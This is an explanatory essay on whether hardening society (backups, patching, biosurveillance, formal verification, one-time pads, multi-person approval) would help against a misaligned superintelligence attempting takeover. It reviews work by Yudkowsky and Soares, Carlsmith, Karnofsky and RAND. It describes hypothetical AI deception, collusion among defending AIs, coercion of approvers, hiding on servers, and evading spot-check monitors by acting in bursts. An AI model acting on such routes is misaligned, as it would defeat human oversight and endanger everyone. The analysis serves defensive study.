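# Does Hardening Society Still Help If a Superintelligence Tries to Take Over?

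## What hardening is, and why its value depends on the futures considered

Societal hardening means changing infrastructure, institutions and habits so that attacks are less likely to succeed or easier to recover from, without changing the AI that might carry them out. Examples include a hospital keeping copies of its records off the network, a city testing its sewage for viruses, and a software company repairing a flaw before criminals find it. Researchers and officials recommend such measures against AI-enabled threats largely because they look useful whatever AI turns out to do. Measures of this kind are usually called "no-regret".

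Whether an investment in hardening counts as "no regret" depends on which futures are considered. *Planning and Preparedness*, from the American policy institute RAND, asks which "no regret" investments would benefit societies today whether or not a new risk materialises. It also asks what practical safeguards, if any, could constrain a superintelligent system. The words "whether or not" account for a future in which the threat never arrives, where backups are still useful because they rescue data from a failed disk. They don't account for one in which the threat arrives and is so strong that the backups make no difference. A takeover by a superintelligence is the future most likely to end that way.

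### Three measures and how they work

An offline backup is a copy of data or software kept disconnected from any network so that a remote attacker cannot alter it. The operator copies the live system at intervals, disconnects the copy, and occasionally tests that it can be restored. Offline backups are commonly used against ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. An organisation with a good offline copy can wipe the infected machines and rebuild them without paying. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis of research written with guidance from over 100 experts, gives this use for offline backups (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The copy protects the organisation's ability to resume work, but it does not keep stolen records secret. If an intruder corrupted the system months before anyone noticed, the copies may be corrupted too.

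Biosurveillance is routine testing of people, wastewater or air to detect outbreaks early, including outbreaks of unknown pathogens. Public-health laboratories already test sewage for poliovirus and for the virus that causes COVID-19, because infected people can shed both without feeling ill. Unknown pathogens are harder to detect because a test for a named virus would miss them. The laboratory instead has to read the genetic material in a sample broadly and watch for any that increases from week to week. Early detection gives people more time to respond, but it saves lives only if somebody acts on the warning, with contact tracing, quarantine or stockpiled medicines.

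Patching means finding and repairing software flaws before attackers use them. Someone discovers a flaw, the maker writes a fix, and users install it, as they do with a phone's regular security updates. Users stay exposed until they install the fix. In June 2026 the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026), which serve Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, warned that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation. They urged faster patching, and told organisations to assume breaches and prepare to recover from them. AI also speeds up repair. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), cites work by OpenAI in which AI found and validated nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted patches for them. Maintainers must still accept a drafted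 patch, and users must install it, before it protects anyone, so these slow human steps may matter more as AI finds flaws faster.

All three measures are useful even without a rogue AI, and officials tend to defend hardening on those grounds. Jonathon Ellison of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told a security conference in August 2026 that "the immediate challenge is not runaway AI" (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). He said the challenge was resilience in a faster environment, given the old systems that organisations still use.

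### Two senses of "no-regret"

Climate policy used the term "no regrets" long before AI policy did. *No Regrets Options*, from the UN's climate panel (IPCC), defines such options as emission cuts with negative net costs, meaning that their direct or indirect benefits are large enough to offset the cost of carrying them out. Vanuatu's climate advisory board (NAB) sets a stricter test, in which benefits such as cheaper energy and cleaner local air must cover the cost without counting the benefit of slowing climate change.

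Applied to AI, the stricter test is quite a strong one. A backup passes if protection against failed disks and ordinary ransomware justifies it even with AI threats counted at zero, which is probably why people expect the label to survive any forecast about AI. But these ordinary benefits continue only while there are still hospitals that own disks and treat patients. A takeover could end them, leaving only the benefits gained before then. The measure's value therefore depends on when a takeover happens, as well as on whether the measure would have helped to stop it.

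Decision theorists work with a different comparison. Regret, for them, is how far an option falls short of the best available option in a given future. A measure is no-regret in this best-option sense if it never falls short of the best alternative in any future considered. The cost-covering sense is much easier to satisfy. Suppose a hospital can afford either offline backups or a patching team, and each would repay its cost in every future on the list. Both are then no-regret in the cost-covering sense. But if backups do more good in a future full of ransomware, and patching does more in a future full of data theft, neither is no-regret in the best-option sense, because each is sometimes the wrong purchase. (The disagreement runs only one way so long as doing nothing is among the alternatives: a measure that always at least matches doing nothing must also cover its costs.)

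Below, "no-regret" on its own has the cost-covering sense. A low-regret measure brings a net benefit in most of the futures considered and loses little in the rest. A measure that fails either test may still be worth taking. In 1995, the IPCC found significant no-regrets opportunities in most countries, but also held that the risk of damage from climate change gave reasons to go beyond them.

### Superintelligence, misalignment and takeover

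A misaligned AI pursues goals that its makers and users did not intend. Bengio and colleagues define misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. This definition covers an AI that hates no one but single-mindedly pursues the wrong goal.

Superintelligence means an AI far better than the best humans and human organisations at nearly all intellectual work. To set the threshold, Genewein and colleagues imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably beat them on virtually any problem, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. Genewein and colleagues stress that it would still be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", since physics and the theory of computation limit it too.

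A takeover is an AI or group of AIs gaining power over humanity that humans cannot take back. This is narrower than loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues use for any system that comes to operate outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it. An uncontrolled program running on rented servers might fit that definition without having power over anyone.

A takeover would be possible if the AI had a decisive advantage, meaning a lead so large that no rival or coalition of rivals could stop it, and so durable that they could not catch up. The idea is more familiar from competition between states. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) describes a race driven by the expectation that the first state to build human-level general AI will enjoy an "overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage", and treats this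 expectation as a belief that makes the race dangerous. A misaligned superintelligence raises the question of whether the AI itself, rather than a state, could gain such an advantage.

An attack route is a way an AI could cause harm or gain power, such as hacking, engineered disease or persuasion. Backups and patching help against hacking, and biosurveillance helps against disease. None of the three helps against persuasion, so even together they are not a general defence.

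### Four futures

With these terms it is possible to separate four futures. The division is a working device, and other writers cut the possibilities differently.

Human misuse is the closest to what we experience today. For example, a criminal group might use an AI model to write convincing emails to hospital staff, get into the network and lock the patient records. The AI does what its users ask. The criminals want money, make mistakes and can go to prison.

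A rogue AI of limited ability might be an agent that a company runs to manage its servers. It starts acquiring computing power for purposes nobody gave it and interferes with the tools that would shut it down. It is better than most people at some tasks and worse at others, and competent investigators can track it. Their job is harder than it would be with a human fugitive, because the system may have backups of itself. An AI's code and memory can be copied without loss, as Genewein and colleagues point out.

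In a much stranger scenario, a misaligned superintelligence has capable rivals. Several companies or states run systems of roughly equal superhuman ability. One system tries to seize the data centres and power supplies it needs, and the others can spot the intrusion, repair the flaws and push back. The rivals need not be friendly to humanity, as long as they have the ability and some reason to resist. They might also strike a bargain with the attacker, and humans would then face all of them together.

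The remaining case is an unrivalled misaligned superintelligence, which may be one system or a great many copies acting together. It is so far ahead that no human organisation or other AI can keep it in check, and it has a decisive advantage or is close to one. It can prepare for years without revealing its aims, or use several attack routes on the same day.

These futures can follow one another. A defence built against criminals may still be in place when a limited rogue AI appears, and that AI may not stay limited.

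*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a RAND paper on resilience as a source of national advantage, illustrates how much the list of futures matters. It sets out four scenarios of a different kind, graded by how far the damage from AI offsets its benefits. They range from occasional small incidents to a "firestorm" in which the damage greatly exceeds the benefits but stops short of human extinction. Resilience becomes more valuable at each step. In the mild scenarios it gives a firm or nation a slight edge, and in the worst it is likely a matter of survival. This pattern is plausible within the range the paper covers, which deliberately excludes extinction because its subject is the middle ground. Extending the pattern would suggest that hardening is worth most against a superintelligence. But hardening could just as well become worthless once the attacker outmatches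 every defence, and scenarios that stop short of that point can't be used to determine which is true.

### Avoid, defend, remedy

Much current usage goes back to *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which divides responses to AI risk into two kinds. Capability-modifying interventions affect which AI systems exist and who can use them, for instance by training a model to refuse harmful requests. Adaptation takes the systems and their spread as given and reduces the resulting harm. Climate policy similarly includes both cutting emissions and building flood defences. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language companion to the paper, adds the example of road deaths, which began to fall around 1970 although the number of vehicles kept growing. Seatbelts, airbags, speed limits and new attitudes to drink-driving all contributed.

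The framework follows a causal chain with five links: someone develops an AI capability, it spreads, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, an initial harm occurs, and wider impact follows. Adaptation works on the last three links. Bernardi and colleagues illustrate the chain with spear phishing, which uses deceptive emails tailored to their recipients. A criminal uses AI to write such emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, obtains secret documents, and sells them to a foreign state.

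- To avoid the harmful use, the company makes its employees' names and contact details harder to collect.
- To defend once the emails are on their way, it trains staff to recognise them, and restricts sensitive files to a few people who need a colleague's approval to open them.
- To remedy the theft after it has happened, it relies on false documents planted among the real ones, which make the haul less useful to the buyer.

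Patching belongs under defence and offline backups under remedy. Biosurveillance could go under either, depending on whether the initial harm is the first infections or the epidemic. According to the paper, one case can fit the chain in several equally valid ways.

Bernardi and colleagues favour adaptation mainly because AI capabilities spread. Training a model to the level of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As costs fall, more people can build a given capability, and some will leave the safeguards off. This argument fits human misuse much better than an unrivalled superintelligence, where the danger comes from a single system at the front. The recommendation to use defensive AI has the same limit. Widely available models may lag behind the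 most advanced ones, so defenders with access to the best systems could find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. But if the most advanced system is itself the attacker, the defenders have the weaker AI.

The paper does consider a gradual loss of control. Companies, governments and armies hand more and more decisions to AI because it seems efficient, until no human can oversee the result. If the systems are misaligned, this could end in an existential catastrophe. One proposed remedy is for government agencies to remove harmful AI decision-makers from critical roles, much as antitrust agencies act against companies. That requires a government with the power to do it, and by definition no such government remains after a completed takeover. Remedies can still help after a failed attempt. Otherwise, hardening would have to work before a takeover is complete, and the case for it must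 answer the objection that a superintelligence would simply defeat it. The paper also warns that adaptation offers no failsafe guarantee.

### Resilience and the evidence for it

Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" for a society's capacity to adapt, by which they mean its capacity to repeatedly assess risks, assess possible responses, put responses in place and measure whether they work. They had seen no sustained discussion of "AI resilience" in print, but by February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* had a section on it. Bengio and colleagues define resilience somewhat more broadly there, as the ability to resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it and adapt afterwards. Finding and patching flaws helps a society resist, early-detection networks help it absorb a biological attack while it is under way, and offline backups help it recover. Adapting means changing the system so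 that the next shock does less damage.

Bengio and colleagues call current efforts "uneven and largely untested". They find little concrete evidence on how well most measures work in an AI context, though some, such as procedures for responding to cyberattacks, are relatively mature. Their examples draw on precedents that did not involve AI. Such precedents are a decent guide to human misuse, where AI makes familiar criminals faster, but a much poorer guide to an opponent that studies the defence and plans around it. Their table of examples covers biological and chemical attacks, cyberattacks, synthetic media and manipulation, and measures that cut across risks. It has no row for loss of control, though they do suggest keeping humans in the decision loop for problems of reliability and control.

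They also leave open whether AI will help defenders more than attackers. Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches for unknown software flaws, reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit one in 2025, but attackers can use the same kind of tool to find flaws to exploit. For biology, they cite one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage and that AI may increase it.

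## The argument that hardening fails against a superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubt that hardening would save anyone from a misaligned superintelligence, whichever side AI favours in everyday crime. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) includes the story of a rogue AI called Sable. In an online supplement they ask whether the world would be better prepared if that story started later. They concede that it could become a little more secure, but expect even a massive effort to make little difference. Their case has four premises, though they don't number them:

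1. The known attack routes are hard to close.
2. If defenders close one route, a superintelligence will find another.
3. Humans cannot foresee some of the routes.
4. An AI able to secure the whole internet would itself be dangerous, so defenders cannot simply hand it the job.

They conclude that hardening the world against even the most obvious routes would be more difficult than anything humanity has ever done, and that it "almost surely wouldn't work". They think the realistic time to stop a rogue superintelligence is before anyone creates it.

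### The routes people know about

Yudkowsky and Soares give DNA synthesis as an example. Commercial laboratories make DNA to order, and a malicious customer could order genetic material from a dangerous virus. Governments could require laboratories to screen their orders, but Yudkowsky and Soares ask what happens if American laboratories comply and one somewhere else will accept a suspicious order for a high enough price. They also ask what the screening would consist of. A list of known viruses such as smallpox misses anything that isn't on the list. A more intelligent check might catch new designs, but a clever enough AI could try to fool it. They note that the rules in mid-2025 were patchy and at an early stage.

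Yudkowsky and Soares cite the American telephone network as evidence on network security, because it has holes that let foreign spies listen to US officials' calls and that regulators have struggled to fix. They expect fairly simple AI tools to find and repair many superficial flaws across the world's networks, but think the problems run much deeper. They also warn against confusing the enormous effort that might improve security a little with current efforts, which they consider far smaller and useless for this purpose.

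These examples show that institutions move slowly and that a gap in one country can undo the rules in another, but they leave open whether enough time and money could close the gaps. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't depend on the answer, because they think the story would end the same way even if humanity secured both the internet and every DNA laboratory.

### Substitutes and surprises

A rogue superintelligence that could use neither might start a cult, or buy robots and have them build a private laboratory. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would most likely find a route that nobody today can anticipate. More generally, they argue that any channel through which a superintelligence can do good is also a channel through which it can do harm. Its makers would have to leave some channel open, or there would be no point in building it.

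The principle is hard to dispute, but it doesn't settle how much harm an AI could do through a given channel, or how fast. An AI that founds a religion, for example, has to win people over, and any of them might talk to a journalist. If the AI would have preferred to order DNA online, blocking that option leaves it with a plan it considers no better and probably worse. How much this helps depends on how much worse the second plan is. A superintelligence with dozens of excellent plans might lose very little when defenders block its favourite.

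Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, gives a more detailed account of the routes humans would miss in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (2025). He calls the core problem "superhuman strategies", meaning plans for gaining power that humans could not have thought of, or could not recognise as dangerous while the AI was carrying them out.

Defenders can also lose to plans they could have thought of. Carlsmith imagines two equally skilled robbers, one trying to steal a painting from a museum and the other hired to protect it. The protector could have come up with any of the possible thefts, but there are too many to block beforehand, and most look innocent until it is too late.

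### Whether AI could do the defending

Yudkowsky and Soares argue against relying on an AI to find the routes of attack that humans cannot foresee, because an AI smart enough to overhaul the internet until a superintelligence could find no gap would almost surely be dangerous too.

In *Option control*, a set of notes from autumn 2024, Carlsmith considers a sharper version of this argument, the hypothesis that only another superintelligent agent can stop a superintelligent agent from having a decisive advantage. If this is true, humanity would have to rely for protection on several superintelligent agents that could take over together if they chose to cooperate. Carlsmith doesn't endorse the hypothesis, which he calls "worryingly plausible" but not fully obvious. He is also not convinced that preventing superintelligences from coordinating is impossible.

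In the 2025 essay, Carlsmith makes a weaker claim. He thinks hardening the world against a superintelligence will very plausibly require superhuman capability, unless defence has a large natural advantage. But people might build up to that capability by combining many weaker or more specialised systems with some human work, rather than using an agent of the same kind as the attacker.

Current software repair illustrates this disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares. The AI that OpenAI used to find flaws in the Linux kernel didn't need to be able to take over the world. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that such flaws are superficial. More of the same work might eventually close the deep gaps too, or closing them might require the broad understanding and long-range planning that would make the defending AI a threat. The Linux result can't settle this, because nobody has tested a repaired network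 against a superintelligence.

Any AI helpers would also have to be on the defenders' side. Carlsmith distinguishes trusted labour, done by humans and by AI too weak to scheme, from untrusted labour, done by systems that might be working with the attacker. An untrusted system asked to harden a network might deliberately leave a hole in it. He considers it "extremely dicey" to rely on such help against a superintelligence, although he doubts that every defending AI could join the plot. An AI that patches software at a biology laboratory in Indonesia, for instance, may have no practical way to collude with a superintelligence on an OpenAI server farm. The same worry comes up in the dispute over *AI 2027*, a written takeover scenario. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin objects that the scenario keeps everyone else's defences roughly constant while the leading AI advances rapidly.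 In the discussion of *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, asks how the defensive tools would get built.

Carlsmith thinks that robustly blocking a superintelligence's options looks extremely challenging without trusted help that is better than human, and he is very sceptical of any safety plan that depends on doing so. But he thinks that making a takeover harder could still affect whether a superintelligence chooses to attempt one, even if some routes stay open.

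### Many routes and many steps

The more routes to a takeover there are, the less likely defenders are to close them all. Suppose there are 10 routes, and defenders have a 0.9 chance of closing each, independently of the others. Their chance of closing all 10 is 0.9^10, or about 0.35. With 30 routes it is about 0.04. To have a 0.9 chance of closing all 30, they would need a chance of roughly 0.9965 on each one. These figures are invented, and show only how quickly small weaknesses add up. If there is also an unforeseen route that defenders have no chance of closing, their chance of closing every route is zero.

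The attacker has a similar problem along any single route. Suppose an attack needs five steps, such as getting money, recruiting helpers and avoiding notice, and each independently succeeds with probability 0.8. The chance that all five succeed is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so the attack fails about two times in three. If hardening lowers each step's probability to 0.6, the overall chance falls to about 0.08.

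The many-routes calculation favors the attacker because the defenders must block every route, while the many-steps calculation favors the defenders because the attacker must complete every step. A real takeover attempt would probably involve several routes with several steps each, so neither calculation is enough to determine who has the advantage without assumptions about retries, detection, and whether the routes and steps succeed or fail independently.

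Retries help the attacker. If an AI can try ten separate five-step routes and loses nothing when it fails, its chance of succeeding at least once is about 0.98. Hardening that lowers its chance of success at each step to 0.6 brings this down to about 0.55, which is a large improvement but still a weak defence when human control of the world is at stake.

Detecting a failed attempt can prevent further attempts. Suppose that after each failure there is a 0.9 chance that people notice and permanently shut the AI down. Then even with no other limit on retries, the AI's overall chance of success rises only from 0.33 to about 0.35. If the chance of shutdown is 0.5, it rises to about 0.49.

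Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist, makes a related point in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) about people who want an AI's help with dangerous weapons. They need to get past the AI's refusal only once if that is the only safeguard, but they have to avoid detection every time if someone is also watching for suspicious requests. His example concerns human misuse, but an AI that needs many separate actions to gain power would also have to avoid detection each time.

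Spot checks are less likely to catch an AI that needs fewer bad actions. In one of Carlsmith's examples, reviewers check one in every thousand of an AI's actions, and the AI needs five bad actions to escape. The chance that they check none of those five is about 0.995. If the AI needed a thousand bad actions, the chance that they check none of them would fall to about 0.37. But the AI might carry out all thousand in a short burst, before anyone could respond. And if humans can't recognise the strategy when they see it, checking every action wouldn't help.

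Both calculations also assume that outcomes are independent, which is doubtful here. Suppose all 10 defences hold if the AI's capability is below some level, and all fail if it is above. If there is a 0.9 chance that the AI is below that level, defenders have a 0.9 chance of closing every route, instead of 0.35. Correlation can also help the attacker. If the skill that gets the AI through one step also gets it through the rest, its chance of completing a five-step route could be as high as 0.8, instead of 0.33.

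Superintelligence is a common cause that would affect every route and every step at once. The 0.8 chance of success per step is also too low if the AI outmatches the defenders everywhere. At 0.99 per step, a five-step attack succeeds with probability 0.95, and adding steps gives very little protection.

### Winning by numbers

An AI might not need to be superintelligent to have this many chances. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that enough roughly human-level AIs could overpower humanity.

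He begins with an AI that can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer. Using a framework by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he assumes that training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. In his example, the first one is trained around 2036, and its developer could then use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over a thousand times the workforce of Google or Intel, and perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and research ways to run more cheaply, so their numbers could reach billions.

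Karnofsky supposes that these AIs want to overthrow humanity and cooperate to do it. His argument is about whether they could succeed, not whether they would try. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, he has little sympathy for anyone highly confident that a takeover would or would not happen.

Karnofsky agrees that humans could make things harder for the AIs by switching off servers, but he expects the AIs to find somewhere safe to run. They might persuade or threaten people into renting property for them, or make a company's servers appear to be doing ordinary work. He also expects some warning signs, but compares the situation to a revolution, in which people avoid hopeless attacks and then move quickly when they see a chance to win together. He doesn't think a balance of power between companies and governments would help if the AIs on every side coordinated.

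Hundreds of millions of copies could search for software flaws at the same time and greatly outnumber the people who repair them, but each flaw would be one that a skilled person could find. That makes hardening a different problem here than against a superintelligence with plans beyond human understanding. Karnofsky's account of how AIs might hide on company servers relies partly on his impression that security holes are widespread, and patching would make them less so. Defenders could also run many copies, if those copies were loyal. The estimated number of copies would fall to a tenth if each needed ten times as much computing power to do the same work.

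### How far the argument carries

The argument is weakest when applied to human misuse. A criminal gang can switch methods, but it has limited money and skills, and most of its methods are familiar. Defenders can use ordinary AI tools to hinder it without building anything that could secure the whole internet. They also don't need to close every route, and closing nine out of ten would be a great success. If they close each of 10 routes with probability 0.9, they will leave one open on average, and an attack through it might badly disrupt a hospital for a month without ending human control of the world.

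A rogue AI of limited ability could still exploit slow software patching and gaps in DNA screening. But whenever it had to change its plan, it would lose time and give investigators more chances to notice it. Humans would also be more likely to recognise its plans, and defenders might have AI at least as capable as the attacker. Carlsmith finds hardening much more promising against systems like this, partly because people could use them to prepare for stronger ones. But he warns that their abilities may be uneven, so an AI that is unremarkable at most things might be superhuman at hacking. A limited AI would also stop being very limited if it managed to run a hundred million copies of itself, as in Karnofsky's argument. Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion therefore doesn't fully apply to a limited rogue AI, but defenders would have to keep it limited.

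If a misaligned superintelligence has capable rivals, the outcome depends largely on whose side they take. Barak argues that the harm a hostile agent can do depends on its relative power. North Korea's present arsenal might have let it rule the world two hundred years ago, he says, but today it is a poor and isolated state. He grants that a lone superintelligence bent on destroying humanity would succeed. Where many actors have superintelligence, however, he expects defenders to cope as long as they use more of it than attackers do. They could close known routes of attack faster and discover dangerous technologies first. Systems able to secure the internet would still be dangerous, but they would exist whether or not anyone used them for defence. Karnofsky's reply about coordination is the main objection, because the same systems could leave holes for the attacker or join it.

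All four premises are strongest against an unrivalled superintelligence, partly by definition, since an AI that nobody can keep in check is one whose opponents' defences have failed or soon will. It is harder to establish that a misaligned superintelligence would reach this position even in a world that had prepared for it. A review of the book in Lawfare lists whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity among the questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave unsettled. Their wording also varies. *Resources for Chapter 6*, which accompanies a chapter called "We'd Lose", describes trying to counter or contain superintelligent AIs as "a dicey affair", which is milder than "almost surely".

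*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* is a commentary on a RAND paper that defends practical safeguards such as cryptography and disconnected networks. The commentary accepts that hardening could fail if AI advances very quickly, or if a superintelligence invents weapons as new to us as the atomic bomb once was. Even a much simpler attack would be hard to rule out. An AI might kill 1 per cent of the population and frighten everyone else into submission, and to prevent that, defenders would have to protect water, food, power stations, vehicles and existing weapons. The commentary doubts that governments take the danger seriously enough to do this. It still favours trying, because making one company's AI safe would not protect people from an openly available model whose safeguards a careless or malicious user had removed, while hardening that worked would protect them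 from anyone's AI.

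## Defences that rest on physical and mathematical limits

Most defences fail against a clever enough attacker, but a few might work however clever the attacker is, because getting round them would require something that mathematics or physics rules out. In the RAND report *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards* (2025), Vermeer and Heitzenrater hypothesise that such limits make reliable safeguards against a superintelligence feasible. They think these safeguards could make an attack slower, more expensive and easier to notice, but they don't promise perfect defence. They say that security engineers and AI researchers still have to test the idea.

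Vermeer and Heitzenrater build on earlier RAND work by Edward Geist and Alvin Moon, *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), which offers a preliminary framework for identifying fundamental limits. They draw on three kinds of limits. Computational complexity limits how fast anyone can solve certain problems, and information theory limits what anyone can learn from a given signal. An AI also needs a physical means of changing anything in the physical world, such as a robot or a person willing to help.

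None of these is a limit on intelligence itself. The company Pebblebed notes on its blog that mathematics has no concept of intelligence precise enough to prove theorems about, whereas computer scientists can say exactly what makes a problem hard. A theorem can show that nobody, however clever, could work out a secret from certain information, but it can't show that a superintelligence would have only that information.

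### Alice, Bob and AIvan

In Vermeer and Heitzenrater's example, Alice and Bob exchange a message while an AI called AIvan tries to read it. AIvan becomes stronger step by step, from an AI that can discover stored encryption keys to one that can invent new physics. Alice and Bob respond by adding layers of protection. They move their keys offline, use Faraday shielding (a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals), and adopt post-quantum algorithms (ciphers meant to withstand quantum computers). Finally, they fall back on a one-time pad generated from true randomness.

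Unlike the pad, a cipher relies on the attacker running out of time. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so a machine that tried 10³⁰ of them every second would need more than 10²⁹ times the age of the universe to try them all. But an attacker who found a shortcut wouldn't have to try them all, and mathematicians haven't proved that the ciphers in everyday use have no shortcuts.

Complexity theory doesn't settle whether mathematical limits would stop a superintelligence, because many of its results concern the worst case. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, writes that sorting a list stays feasible for almost any amount of data, while finding the shortest route through a set of cities (the travelling salesman problem) quickly goes from fast to impossible as cities are added. But *10 quick takes about AGI* points out that such results rule out a fast method that works on every instance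 of a problem. Someone might still solve a particular instance another way. A delivery company only needs a good route for today's parcels, and an AI planning a takeover only needs one workable plan, so the general hardness of planning offers little protection. Cipher designers try to make nearly every instance hard, which protects defenders better but still rests on a conjecture.

A one-time pad keeps a message secret however much time the attacker has. The pad is a list of random numbers, as long as the message, that only the sender and receiver have. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the word STAY. She shifts each letter forward through the alphabet by the next number on the pad, going back to A after Z. If the numbers are 7, 2, 11 and 20, STAY becomes ZVLS. Bob shifts the letters back by the same numbers.

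AIvan intercepts ZVLS. If the pad is 7, 2, 11, 20, the message is STAY. If the pad is 13, 7, 16, 14, the message is MOVE. For every other string of four letters there is also exactly one pad that would turn it into ZVLS, and all 26⁴ = 456,976 pads were equally likely. Write M for the message and C for the intercepted text. Then P(C = c | M = m) is 1/26⁴ whatever the message m, and Bayes' theorem gives

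P(M = m | C = c) = P(M = m).

If AIvan thought beforehand that the message was 70 per cent likely to be STAY, it should still think so afterwards, because it has learned only that Alice sent four letters. Unlimited computing power wouldn't help, because trying every pad would produce every possible four-letter message, with no way to tell which one Alice sent.

The proof requires the numbers to be truly random, secret, at least as long as the message and never reused. If Alice uses the same pad for two messages, AIvan can subtract one intercepted text from the other. This cancels out the pad and leaves the difference between the messages, which is often enough to work out both. American codebreakers read some Soviet messages from the 1940s because the pads contained duplicated pages.

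The pad also doesn't prevent tampering. If AIvan correctly guesses that the message is STAY, it can make Bob decode MOVE without learning the pad, by adding the difference between the two words to the encrypted letters in transit. Alice and Bob can guard against this with a separate check based on shared random numbers.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) considers an AI unlikely to break limits of this kind, and more likely to find unexpected ways to invalidate the assumptions behind them or behind the systems that rely on them. In the example, AIvan might watch Alice through a camera as she writes, recover the message from her computer's memory, copy the pads while a courier is carrying them, or ask Bob what the message says. It might also jam the channel so that nothing arrives. The contents of one message may also matter very little to an AI that is trying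 to take over the world.

### Approval by several people

Vermeer and Heitzenrater call people "side channels", which are ways for an attacker to bypass a security protocol without breaking it. They argue that an AI can't be sure of persuading anyone, and that each attempt risks discovery. Defenders can make persuasion harder by requiring several people to approve an action, or by splitting a secret among them.

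Suppose an AI needs approval from four people and has a 0.3 chance of persuading each, independently of the others. Its chance of persuading all four is 0.3⁴, or about 0.008. The 0.3 is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. With a 0.9 chance per person, the AI's chance of persuading all four would be about 0.66.

Failed attempts can also expose the AI. If each person who refuses has a 50% chance of reporting the approach, the chance that at least one of the four reports it is about 82%. A persuasive AI might therefore hesitate to try, particularly if it could achieve its aims by waiting.

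Mathematics can guarantee that the AI needs all four people. To split a numerical key, the defenders give three people random numbers and give the fourth the number that makes the total equal the key, wrapping round as with the alphabet. Any three of them can learn nothing about the key from their numbers, for the same reason that AIvan learns nothing from ZVLS. But if one person dies or loses a number, nobody can recover the key. A scheme that works with any three people out of five avoids this problem but is easier for the AI to defeat. With the same 0.3 chance per person, the AI succeeds with probability 0.16, about twenty times as often as when it needs all four.

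The greater difficulty is that an AI could target everyone at once. It might forge an emergency order from the head of the organisation, or threaten everyone's families on the same day. Suppose it has a 0.1 chance of finding a deception that fools everyone. Otherwise it has to persuade people separately, with a probability of about 0.22 for each. Each person still gives in with probability 0.3, so testing people individually would show no change. But the chance that all four approvers give in rises from 0.008 to about 0.10, and it stays above 0.1 even with a hundred approvers.

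Defenders can reduce this risk by choosing approvers who work in different organisations, get their information from different sources and can talk to one another face to face. This also helps against ordinary fraud, but it is hard to say whether it would be enough against a superintelligence. More than a decade ago, Yudkowsky played a superintelligence in a series of role-playing games and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it. He often won, though some gatekeepers held out. These games show that a human can sometimes persuade one person, but we can't use them to estimate how often a superintelligence would persuade four.

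The limits of prediction don't offer much defence against persuasion either. *superintelligence is not omniscience* argues that individual neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, so tiny differences grow until nobody can predict the outcome. But a reply to it observes that human brains also do improbable things fairly reliably, such as getting people to the moon. A persuader doesn't have to forecast every neuron and may only need to know that most people obey an order from their boss.

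### Software with a proof

Formal verification aims to rule out whole classes of flaw before anyone uses the software, whereas patching removes flaws after someone has found them. Engineers write a specification, a precise statement of what the program must and must not do, and then prove that the program meets it. Unlike testing, which checks only the inputs tried, the proof covers every possible input, including those that only a superintelligence would think of.

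*Provably safe systems* (2023), by the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, argues that people should build powerful AI so that it provably meets requirements set by humans, and that no other path guarantees control. Part of the appeal is that checking a proof is much easier than finding one. An untrusted AI could write software along with a proof that it meets the requirements, and a small, simple program could check the proof, so people would not have to trust the AI. This partly answers Yudkowsky and Soares's objection to having an AI secure the internet. The AI might still be dangerous, but hiding a vulnerability in its repairs would be much harder.

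In formally verified software, a superintelligence could hide a flaw only where the specification allowed it. Suppose a hospital's specification lets only authorised accounts open patient records. A proof that the software meets this specification gives no protection if someone talks an administrator into authorising the wrong account. If the specification doesn't cover how long the program takes to respond, the timing might leak information even though the software does exactly what the proof guarantees. Physical harm is even harder to specify. To prove that a DNA synthesiser will never make a dangerous sequence, someone would first have to define "dangerous", which is also a problem in screening DNA orders.

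In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2017), Peterson, Miller and Duettmann call seL4 the best example of an operating system kernel that seems to be secure. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can do. It has a formal proof of its security, and it withstood a simulated attack by a team of experts that, according to Peterson and colleagues, no other software had withstood. They warn, however, that its security assumes an accurate model of the underlying hardware.

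In January 2018, a few months after that paper appeared, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in widely used processors that let programs infer data they had no permission to read. A proof that leaves out this behaviour is still mathematically correct, but it doesn't accurately describe the real computer. An AI trying to get past verified software would therefore have good reason to look for flaws in the hardware first.

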